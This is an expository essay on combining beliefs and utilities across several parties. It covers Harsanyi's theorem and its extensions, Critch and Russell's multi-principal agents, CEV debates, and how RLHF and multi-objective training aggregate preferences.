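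If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, the probabilities would factor out of the sum, leaving Harsanyi's formula. If they had the same utilities, the utilities would factor out, and the combined belief would be a weighted average of theirs. The problem arises only when their beliefs and utilities both differ. Switching to a more permissive theory of rational choice helps little. Mongin and Pivato report that the impossibility remains even if we replace Savage's counterpart of the independence axiom with the much weaker requirement that an option with a better result in every state must be better.

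### Counting only agreement that rests on shared beliefs

Gilboa and colleagues keep Savage's axioms but apply the Pareto condition only to options for which all the parties agree on the probability of each outcome. This excludes the duel, since the gentlemen disagree about who will win. The restricted version of Pareto indifference holds exactly when the combined utility is a weighted sum of the parties' utilities and the combined belief is a weighted sum of their beliefs.

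The result about utilities is Harsanyi's theorem again, but the result about beliefs is more surprising, because the condition doesn't mention how to combine beliefs. Suppose all the parties think an event has a 50% chance. Everyone is then indifferent between a bet that pays off if the event happens and one that pays the same if it doesn't. The combined preference must also rank the two bets equally, so it must give the event a 50% chance. The full proof extends this to every event. The weights on beliefs can differ from the weights on utilities, so a group could give extra weight to a meteorologist's forecasts without giving extra weight to her interests.

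An example from Mongin's paper shows that even shared beliefs can mislead. In an urn, 99% of the balls are black and 1% are white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer then asks each of them whether the total number of white balls drawn is odd or even. Suppose both drew white. Each is 99% sure that the other drew black, and therefore that the total is odd. But the observer knows that only someone who drew a white ball would answer "odd", so both must have drawn white and the total is even.

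Averaging their beliefs gives a 99% probability to something the observer knows is false. Mongin and Pivato use a similar example against Gilboa and colleagues. Since the two people agree on the probabilities, the restricted condition applies, and it requires the observer to prefer a bet on odd to the same bet on even. The two people have different evidence, and averaging their conclusions does not combine that evidence.

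We could instead apply the Pareto condition only to final outcomes and let the planner use the best available probabilities. Mongin and Pivato describe an objection to this by Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse, who argue that no outcome is completely final. For example, winning a house can be described as an outcome, but a more detailed description would treat it as a gamble on the house's future price. They construct a case in which a planner keeps switching between two options as she refines the description.

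In *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, Pivato and Tchouante argue that one theorem shouldn't settle how to combine both beliefs and utilities, because combining beliefs is a question about evidence and combining utilities is a question of ethics. They use events to which people with very different beliefs would assign nearly the same probability. For example, people may disagree about tomorrow's temperature, but if we measured it to enough decimal places, they would all give each possible final digit a probability of about one in ten. Pivato and Tchouante apply a Pareto condition only to bets on such events, in the limit as the disagreement vanishes. The combined utility must then be a weighted sum, but the combined belief can be anything.

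Private evidence doesn't undermine this kind of agreement, because learning that tomorrow will be hot gives almost no information about a distant decimal place. Pivato and Tchouante also describe two related results. In a 2020 paper, Mongin and Pivato applied the Pareto condition only to a source of risk assumed to be objective, and in 2022 Pivato applied it only to agreements that would survive indefinite learning. All three results preserve Harsanyi's conclusion about utilities by dropping the requirement that the combined preference respect every unanimous preference.

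### Letting the weights move

Critch and Russell instead keep the full Pareto condition and let the weights change. In their setting, an agent such as a robot serves several people or organisations, called principals. The principals choose its policy before it observes anything, and each judges the policy by their own beliefs.

In their version of the cake example, a robot can give the whole cake to Alice, give it to Bob or split it. Alice and Bob each assign a utility of 30 to a whole cake, 20 to half and 0 to none, so splitting it gives both 20. Suppose instead that the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure that it is green, so each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this policy to splitting the cake because each expects to win what is in effect a bet on the colour.

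No fixed weights produce this policy. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, the robot gives everything to Alice when r is above ⅔, everything to Bob when r is below ⅓, and half to each when r is in between, whatever the colour. At exactly ⅔, the robot is indifferent between splitting the cake and giving it all to Alice, so it could use the colour to break the tie, but Bob would still never get more than half.

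Critch and Russell's theorem describes all the Pareto-optimal policies. For two principals, a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when there are starting weights w₁ and w₂ such that, after any observations o, the agent chooses the action a that maximises

w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁[u₁ | o, a] + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂[u₂ | o, a].

P₁(o) is the probability that principal 1's original beliefs assigned to those observations, given the agent's actions up to then. E₁[u₁ | o, a] is principal 1's expected utility from the action, calculated from principal 1's beliefs after updating on the observations. The terms for principal 2 work the same way. With equal starting weights and a red cake, the scores are as follows.

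| Decision | Alice's term | Bob's term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | ½ × 0.9 × 30 = 13.5 | 0 | 13.5 |
| Half each | ½ × 0.9 × 20 = 9 | ½ × 0.1 × 20 = 1 | 10 |
| All to Bob | 0 | ½ × 0.1 × 30 = 1.5 | 1.5 |

The proof starts from the fact that, when the agent can pick a policy at random, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum, here w₁E₁[u₁] + w₂E₂[u₂]. This sum is also the expected utility of an imaginary agent that believes it has probability w₁ of living in the world principal 1 describes and having principal 1's utility function, and probability w₂ of living in the world principal 2 describes and having principal 2's utility function. As this agent makes observations, it updates by Bayes' rule, which multiplies each weight by the probability that the corresponding principal gave to those observations. The weights therefore shift towards the principal who predicted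 better. If the principals share beliefs, both weights change by the same factor, so their ratio stays fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

Small differences in forecasts lead to large differences in weight over many events. Suppose ten events happen in a row, and Alice gave each an 80% chance while Bob gave each 60%. If they started with equal weights, Alice's is now (0.8/0.6)¹⁰, or about 18, times Bob's. If Bob gave an event no chance and it happens, his weight falls to zero and stays there.

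### Should a shared AI system settle its owners' bets?

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, explains why Critch wants an agent to work like this. Two nations might consider building a powerful AI system together, or a couple might consider buying a household robot. If a shared system looks worse to each party than a separate one, they will get separate ones, and between nations that could mean an arms race with little time for safety. A policy that lets each party bet on its own beliefs looks better to all of them, so they are more likely to agree on it.

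But this appeal comes entirely from spurious unanimity. In the cake example, total utility is 30 under the bet and 40 if they split the cake, whatever the colour. A system that averages both beliefs and utilities would split the cake and prevent the duel, while one that follows Critch and Russell's formula with equal starting weights would honour the bet and allow the duel, because each gentleman expects to gain 0.1. The choice between these systems depends on what the Pareto condition is for. If the system needs its principals' consent, their expectations matter even when they are mistaken, but if its job is to do what is good for them, it has no reason to allow the duel just because both expect to win.

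The case for honouring bets is weaker if the system knows more than its principals. A robot that already knows the cake will be red would be helping Alice exploit Bob's mistake. Critch and Russell assume that each principal knows what the others believe and still doesn't want to change their mind, and they suggest that future systems should help principals share information first. They also note that the principals must be willing to keep the agreement after losing a bet. This may be too much to ask of a nation whose weight has fallen almost to zero.

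For value hypotheses, the formula has a more natural interpretation, in which the shifting weights are credences that respond to evidence. We assumed earlier that the agent supplies the probabilities of outcomes, so its hypotheses can't disagree about facts. But many religions and political ideologies combine values with predictions. Suppose an agent gives equal credence to two such views, and something happens that had a 90% chance according to the first and a 10% chance according to the second. By Bayes' rule, its credence in the first view should rise to 90%, and the weight of that view's values should rise with it.

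Agreement for opposite reasons can also be a good guide when the parties are rival views that one person is weighing. At most one of the views is true, whereas both duellists are real people and one of them will die. Suppose a funder is unsure about Mongin's bridge. On one view, the old way of life is bad and the bridge will end it, which is worth 10. On the other, the old way of life is precious and the bridge will leave it alone, adding a little convenience worth 1. If the funder gives each view 50% credence, the bridge has an expected value of 5.5, and it is a good idea whichever view is right.

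This works only if the correct values and the correct predictions are linked. The funder should also consider the possibility that the old way of life is precious and the bridge will destroy it, which might be worth −20. If whether the old way of life is bad or precious is independent of whether the bridge will end it, and each is a toss-up, the bridge will end a bad way of life with probability ¼, destroy a precious one with probability ¼, and otherwise just add convenience. It is then worth ¼ × 10 + ¼ × (−20) + ½ × 1 = −2, and the funder shouldn't build it. Seeing the bridge's actual effects also wouldn't give this funder any evidence about which way of life is better, so the weights on the two sets of values shouldn't change.

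## How do builders of AI systems combine several objectives?

An AI system that serves many people or pursues several goals needs a rule for combining the people's preferences or the goals. Some researchers have used Harsanyi's theorem to argue that the rule must be a weighted sum. In practice, the methods used to train today's language models often combine preferences in ways that nobody chose, and some developers deliberately use a nonlinear rule.

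### An AI that serves everyone

The blog post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, online by January 2013, argues that an AI following CEV must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities, or else it could face a choice where it picks an option that is worse for everyone. CEV, or "coherent extrapolated volition", is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. Commenting on a related post, *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), Qiaochu Yuan said that Harsanyi's theorem seemed more relevant than Arrow's.

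The first post replaces Pareto indifference with two premises. The first is that if everybody prefers one option to another, so does the AI. The second is that there is at least one pair of options, C and D, such that everybody prefers C to D. If everybody is indifferent between A and B, then everybody prefers A mixed with a tiny chance of C to B mixed with the same chance of D. The AI must therefore prefer the first mixture too, however tiny the chance, so by continuity it can't prefer B to A. Swapping C and D shows that it can't prefer A to B either, so it is indifferent between them, as Pareto indifference requires.

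Commenters pointed out that the argument assumes a fixed set of people. The theorem doesn't determine whose preferences to combine. The post's author suggested counting everyone alive when superintelligent AI arrives, but this would reward people for having children who share their values and for killing people who don't.

Others objected that real people violate the VNM axioms. The author replied that we can't aggregate people's preferences without first modelling them as coherent. Another commenter expected the extrapolation in CEV to produce coherent preferences, though nobody has specified how that extrapolation would work.

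A harder objection came from bargaining. Suppose one agent wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants to turn it into staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning. An AI that makes neither of them worse off than fighting can't choose paperclips or staples outright, because the other agent would do better by fighting. It has to prefer a coin toss to both certain outcomes, which violates independence. One reply was that the agents could toss the coin first and then build an AI that pursues the winning goal, which would satisfy the axioms. The objector answered that the agents would then have done the bargaining themselves, and the AI wouldn't embody their joint preference.

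Another commenter raised Diamond's objection, with six people and one slice of pie, and suggested that an AI that violates the VNM axioms may not be so terrible. The author answered with an example that doesn't assume the combined preference satisfies them. Suppose two people's utilities are (0, 4) for A, (1, 1) for B and (4, 0) for C, and the AI is equally likely to face a choice between A and B or between B and C. If it always helps whoever would be worse off, it picks B in both cases, and each person gets 1. If it adds utilities, it picks A in the first case and C in the second, and each person expects 2, so both would prefer the AI that adds. Like the earlier argument about choosing policies in advance, this works only before the two people know which choice the AI will face.

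### Training on human feedback

Developers of language models don't start with a utility function for each person. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses and say which they prefer. The developers fit a reward model, which gives each response a score, to these comparisons, and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The usual assumption is that a person with utility function u picks response x over response y with probability

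1 / (1 + e^(−(u(x) − u(y)))).

The probability that x is preferred is 50% if the two utilities are equal, 73% if x's is higher by 1, and 95% if it is higher by 3. Developers fit a single function u to everybody's comparisons, as if one person had made them all, so the training aggregates people's preferences.

In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) ask whether the fitted reward model matches the population's average utility, a target they justify with Harsanyi's theorem. They show that the model can even rank two options in the wrong order. In a version of their example, 70% of people prefer a new option to a default by 1 unit, and the other 30% prefer the default by 10 units. Relative to the default, the new option's average utility is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3, so the default is much better on average. But the first group picks the new option 73% of the time and the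 second almost never does, so the new option wins 51.2% of comparisons, and the reward model scores it about 0.05 above the default. Raising the minority's 10 units to 1,000 would barely change this score, because these people already choose the default nearly every time.

Aouad and colleagues also derive the weight that standard fitting gives each person, assuming that utility is linear in a response's features and that the feature differences between paired responses are normally distributed. Each person's weight is the average of p(1 − p) over the comparisons, where p is the chance that the person picks the first response. That product is 0.25 when the person is equally likely to pick either response, 0.09 when they pick one response 90% of the time, and about 0.01 at 99%. Strong preferences therefore count for less than they would in a plain average.

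The target is also a problem, because the utilities in this model reflect how consistently people choose rather than how they rank gambles. Like Edgeworth's just noticeable difference, this provides a common unit but counts someone who answers decisively as having more at stake than someone who wavers, even if they care equally. Harsanyi's theorem supports adding these numbers only if they are also VNM utilities, and comparisons between sure things can't show that they are.

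### Aiming for the average

The Sign Estimator changes how developers fit the reward model. The standard method fits the model to give a high probability to the choices people made. The new method scores the model only on whether it ranks the chosen response higher. Aouad and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the new method ranks responses by average utility if people's differences from the average are symmetric, so that each deviation is as common as its opposite. Under this assumption, a response wins more than half of its comparisons with another exactly when its average utility is higher.

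The method therefore follows the majority on each pair, and it agrees with Harsanyi's sum when the majority does. It doesn't help in the example with the 30% minority, where opinions are lopsided. The new option still wins 51.2% of comparisons there, so the Sign Estimator also ranks it first. Aouad and colleagues acknowledge that no method can in general recover average utility from such data, citing a 2025 result by Paul Gölz and colleagues. The Sign Estimator corrects an additional distortion, which arises when one function has to fit many different pairs at once.

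The researchers tested the Sign Estimator on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one response to another, for 43,834 pairs. From these probabilities, the researchers derived a utility function for each simulated person and treated the average as the true one. They then fitted reward models to sampled choices. With standard fitting, the angle between the estimated and true average utility vectors was about 63°, and the two ranked roughly 13% of pairs differently. The Sign Estimator reduced these figures to 41° and just under 8%, even though the simulated population wasn't symmetric. It also beat a more complicated method that sorts people into groups and fits a reward model to each. These gains are substantial, but the people were simulated, and the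 experiment didn't measure how asymmetric real opinions are.

### A model that copies a random person

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, also cite Harsanyi to justify aiming for a weighted sum of utilities, but they say standard training does not maximise that sum. They assume that utilities are linear in a response's features. If the model faces the same mix of questions in use as in training, standard training gives each person the same expected welfare as a lottery would. For each question, the lottery picks one of the people who might have labelled it and follows that person's choice.

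If people label without error and each is equally likely to be selected on every question, this is a random dictatorship. In the example with the 30% minority, a random dictator picks the new option 70% of the time, for an average utility of 0.7 × (−2.3) = −1.61. Always choosing the default would give 0, and tossing a coin would give −1.15. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random dictatorship can do arbitrarily badly compared with the best weighted sum.

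To see how much this matters in practice, they estimated people's preferences from four sets of real choices. They then compared a random dictatorship with the utilitarian optimum, measuring welfare as the improvement over choosing at random.

| Choices about | Welfare lost by a random dictatorship |
|---|---|
| Who should get a kidney | 15.7% |
| Which AI response is better | 26.0% |
| Where to send donated food | 31.0% |
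| Whom to save in trolley problems | 41.8% |

The losses are larger where majorities are narrower. They apply to training on human feedback only in the limiting case of error-free labels and equal weights, so they don't measure how much welfare any deployed model loses.

A random dictatorship gives nobody a reason to misreport their preferences, unlike a sum with fixed weights. Choosing by lottery whose preferences decide is also a kind of compromise, whereas a model that maximises the sum completely favours one side on each question, as Armstrong's robot does.

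Wojtowicz and colleagues also propose a way to protect minorities while still maximising a sum. They maximise total welfare subject to a minimum for each person. The solution maximises another weighted sum, which gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the minimum. In the data on AI responses, maximising the ordinary sum leaves some of the 2,387 people worse off than random answers would. A minimum prevents this but lowers average welfare, and most of the loss comes from protecting a small number of people. The extra weights depend on which questions the model will face, so, like weights derived from a Nash bargain, they can't be fixed without knowing the options.

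### Rewarding a product

Other developers deliberately avoid adding objectives together. In *GTALIGN*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a small language model to balance the user's "welfare", U, against the model's, L. Their reward is √(UL), which is zero if either is zero. They compare it with rewarding U alone, L alone, or an equally weighted combination of the two, on tasks in mathematics, writing, ambiguous questions and safety. They report that using √(UL) yields 7.2% more "social welfare" on average.

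But Zhu and colleagues define social welfare as √(UL), the same quantity they trained the model to maximise. A fairer test compares the models on the plain average of U and L, which we can calculate from their reported scores. The table gives means over the four tasks.

| Reward used in training | √(UL) | Average of U and L |
|---|---|---|
| U only | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| L only | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Equal combination | 0.59 | 0.62 |
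| Product | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The product still comes first on every task and overall. The 7.2% is its average lead over the best alternative on each task. That lead shrinks to about 4% on the plain average, so the measure overstates the product's advantage.

The product's higher plain average means that training with the equal combination fell short of the best possible result. It is not evidence that a product is the better goal, because the equal combination rewards the plain average directly, and a model trained perfectly on it would by definition have the highest plain average. The product may have done better because it puts more pressure on whichever score is lower, and the model trained on the equal combination had a lower score for the user than for itself on all four tasks.

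The scores also probably don't measure welfare. Half of U comes from the quality of the answer, usually as judged by another language model, and the rest from the length of the response and of the reasoning before it. L combines quality and length with marks for using the right format and for reasoning correctly about a table of payoffs. In a small study with three human raters, the model trained on the product averaged 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.73 for a version trained only on example answers. Zhu and colleagues didn't include the model trained on the equal combination, so the study doesn't show whether people prefer the results of a product to those of a sum.

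### What a concave transformation does

Ranking single responses by √(UL) is the same as ranking them by log U + log L, so it amounts to passing each reward through a concave function before adding. Raising a score from 0.2 to 0.3 adds as much to the logarithm as raising it from 0.6 to 0.9, so a given increase counts for more when it is made to the lower score. A response with scores of 0.3 and 0.8 ranks higher under plain addition than one with 0.5 and 0.55, but adding logarithms reverses the order.

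The two formulas can rank models differently when chance is involved, which matters because training maximises the average reward over many responses. Suppose one model always scores 0.5 on both measures. Another scores 0.64 on both nine times out of ten, and 0.01 on both otherwise. The average of √(UL) is higher for the second model, at 0.58 compared with 0.5. The average of log U + log L is higher for the first, because logarithms fall steeply near zero. A developer who adds logarithms therefore also chooses to be very cautious about occasional terrible responses.

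As with square roots of welfare, adding the logarithms of scores is compatible with Harsanyi's theorem if each party's VNM utility is the logarithm of its score. A score from an automatic judge isn't necessarily a VNM utility, so a developer who transforms scores before adding them may still be combining utilities linearly.

We can't defend √(UL) in this way, because √(UL) violates Pareto indifference, as does an egalitarian who prefers one of Ann and Bob's two coin tosses to the other. Suppose one model scores either 0.9 on both measures or 0.1 on both, with even odds, while another is equally likely to score 0.9 on the first measure and 0.1 on the second, or the reverse. The average of √(UL) is 0.5 for the first model and 0.3 for the second, although each party has even odds of getting 0.9 or 0.1 with either model.

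The violation may not matter much in this case. L is a list of things the developers want from a response, and a language model that formats its answer badly hasn't lost out the way Bob has. The developers can treat √(UL) as a single view of what makes a response good, in which quality in one respect is worth little without quality in the other. The objection is stronger when the scores represent different groups of users.

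### Objectives that discount the future differently

The examples so far involve single choices, but many AI systems make long series of them. Developers usually train these systems with Markovian rewards, which are given at each step and depend only on the current situation and action. The agent maximises the total, after multiplying each reward by a discount factor once for every step of delay. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows that Harsanyi's theorem conflicts with Markovian rewards if the objectives have different discount factors.

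Pitis gives the example of an agent that can work or play each day. Play is worth 0.5 on the day it happens and has a discount factor of 0.5, so play tomorrow is worth half as much as play today. Work is worth 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two values with equal weights.

| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
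| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same table, so it puts off work again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis adds dynamic consistency to Harsanyi's premises, which requires the agent to rank tomorrow's plans the same way today as it will tomorrow. These premises cannot all hold alongside two technical conditions, one of which allows objectives to have any discount factors.

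We can see why by comparing two plans that begin with the same action. Let d₁ and d₂ be the differences in their value tomorrow, according to the two objectives. By Harsanyi's theorem, the combined difference tomorrow is w₁d₁ + w₂d₂. Today, each objective discounts its own difference, by γ₁ or γ₂, so the combined difference is w₁γ₁d₁ + w₂γ₂d₂. If the combined preference is dynamically consistent and has its own discount factor γ, then

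w₁γ₁d₁ + w₂γ₂d₂ = γ(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂).

This has to hold for every pair of plans. Plans that differ only according to the first objective give γ = γ₁, and plans that differ only according to the second give γ = γ₂, so the discount factors must all be equal. If they are, an ordinary weighted sum of the rewards works.

Pitis lets the weights change. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. The weights in the example both start at 1, and after a day they are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Playing on the second day adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while working adds 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent works as planned. The reward is no longer Markovian in the original sense, because it depends on how much time has passed. But the agent only has to remember one extra number for each objective, not its whole history. The weights in Critch and Russell's formula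 also change, but they depend on how well each party predicted events.

The drawback of this solution is that the agent follows the first day's preferences forever. The ratio of work's weight to play's grows by a factor of 1.8 each day, reaching about 357 after ten days. If the objectives belong to different people, the most patient person eventually controls everything. Pitis considers this a strong argument against relying on dynamic consistency over long periods, since people's preferences change and later generations shouldn't have to follow those of their ancestors.

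As a compromise, Pitis proposes "historical discounting", in which the agent mixes its inherited weights with fresh ones at every step. In one example, the agent gradually comes to want a day of play every ten days. If it uses only the inherited weights, it plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.20 by the first day's standards. If it uses fresh weights every day, it plays for five days before settling into the new pattern, and the value falls to 2.64. If 90% of the weight at each step is inherited, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day. This is worth 3.11, so the agent loses little by its original standards and still adapts to its new preferences.
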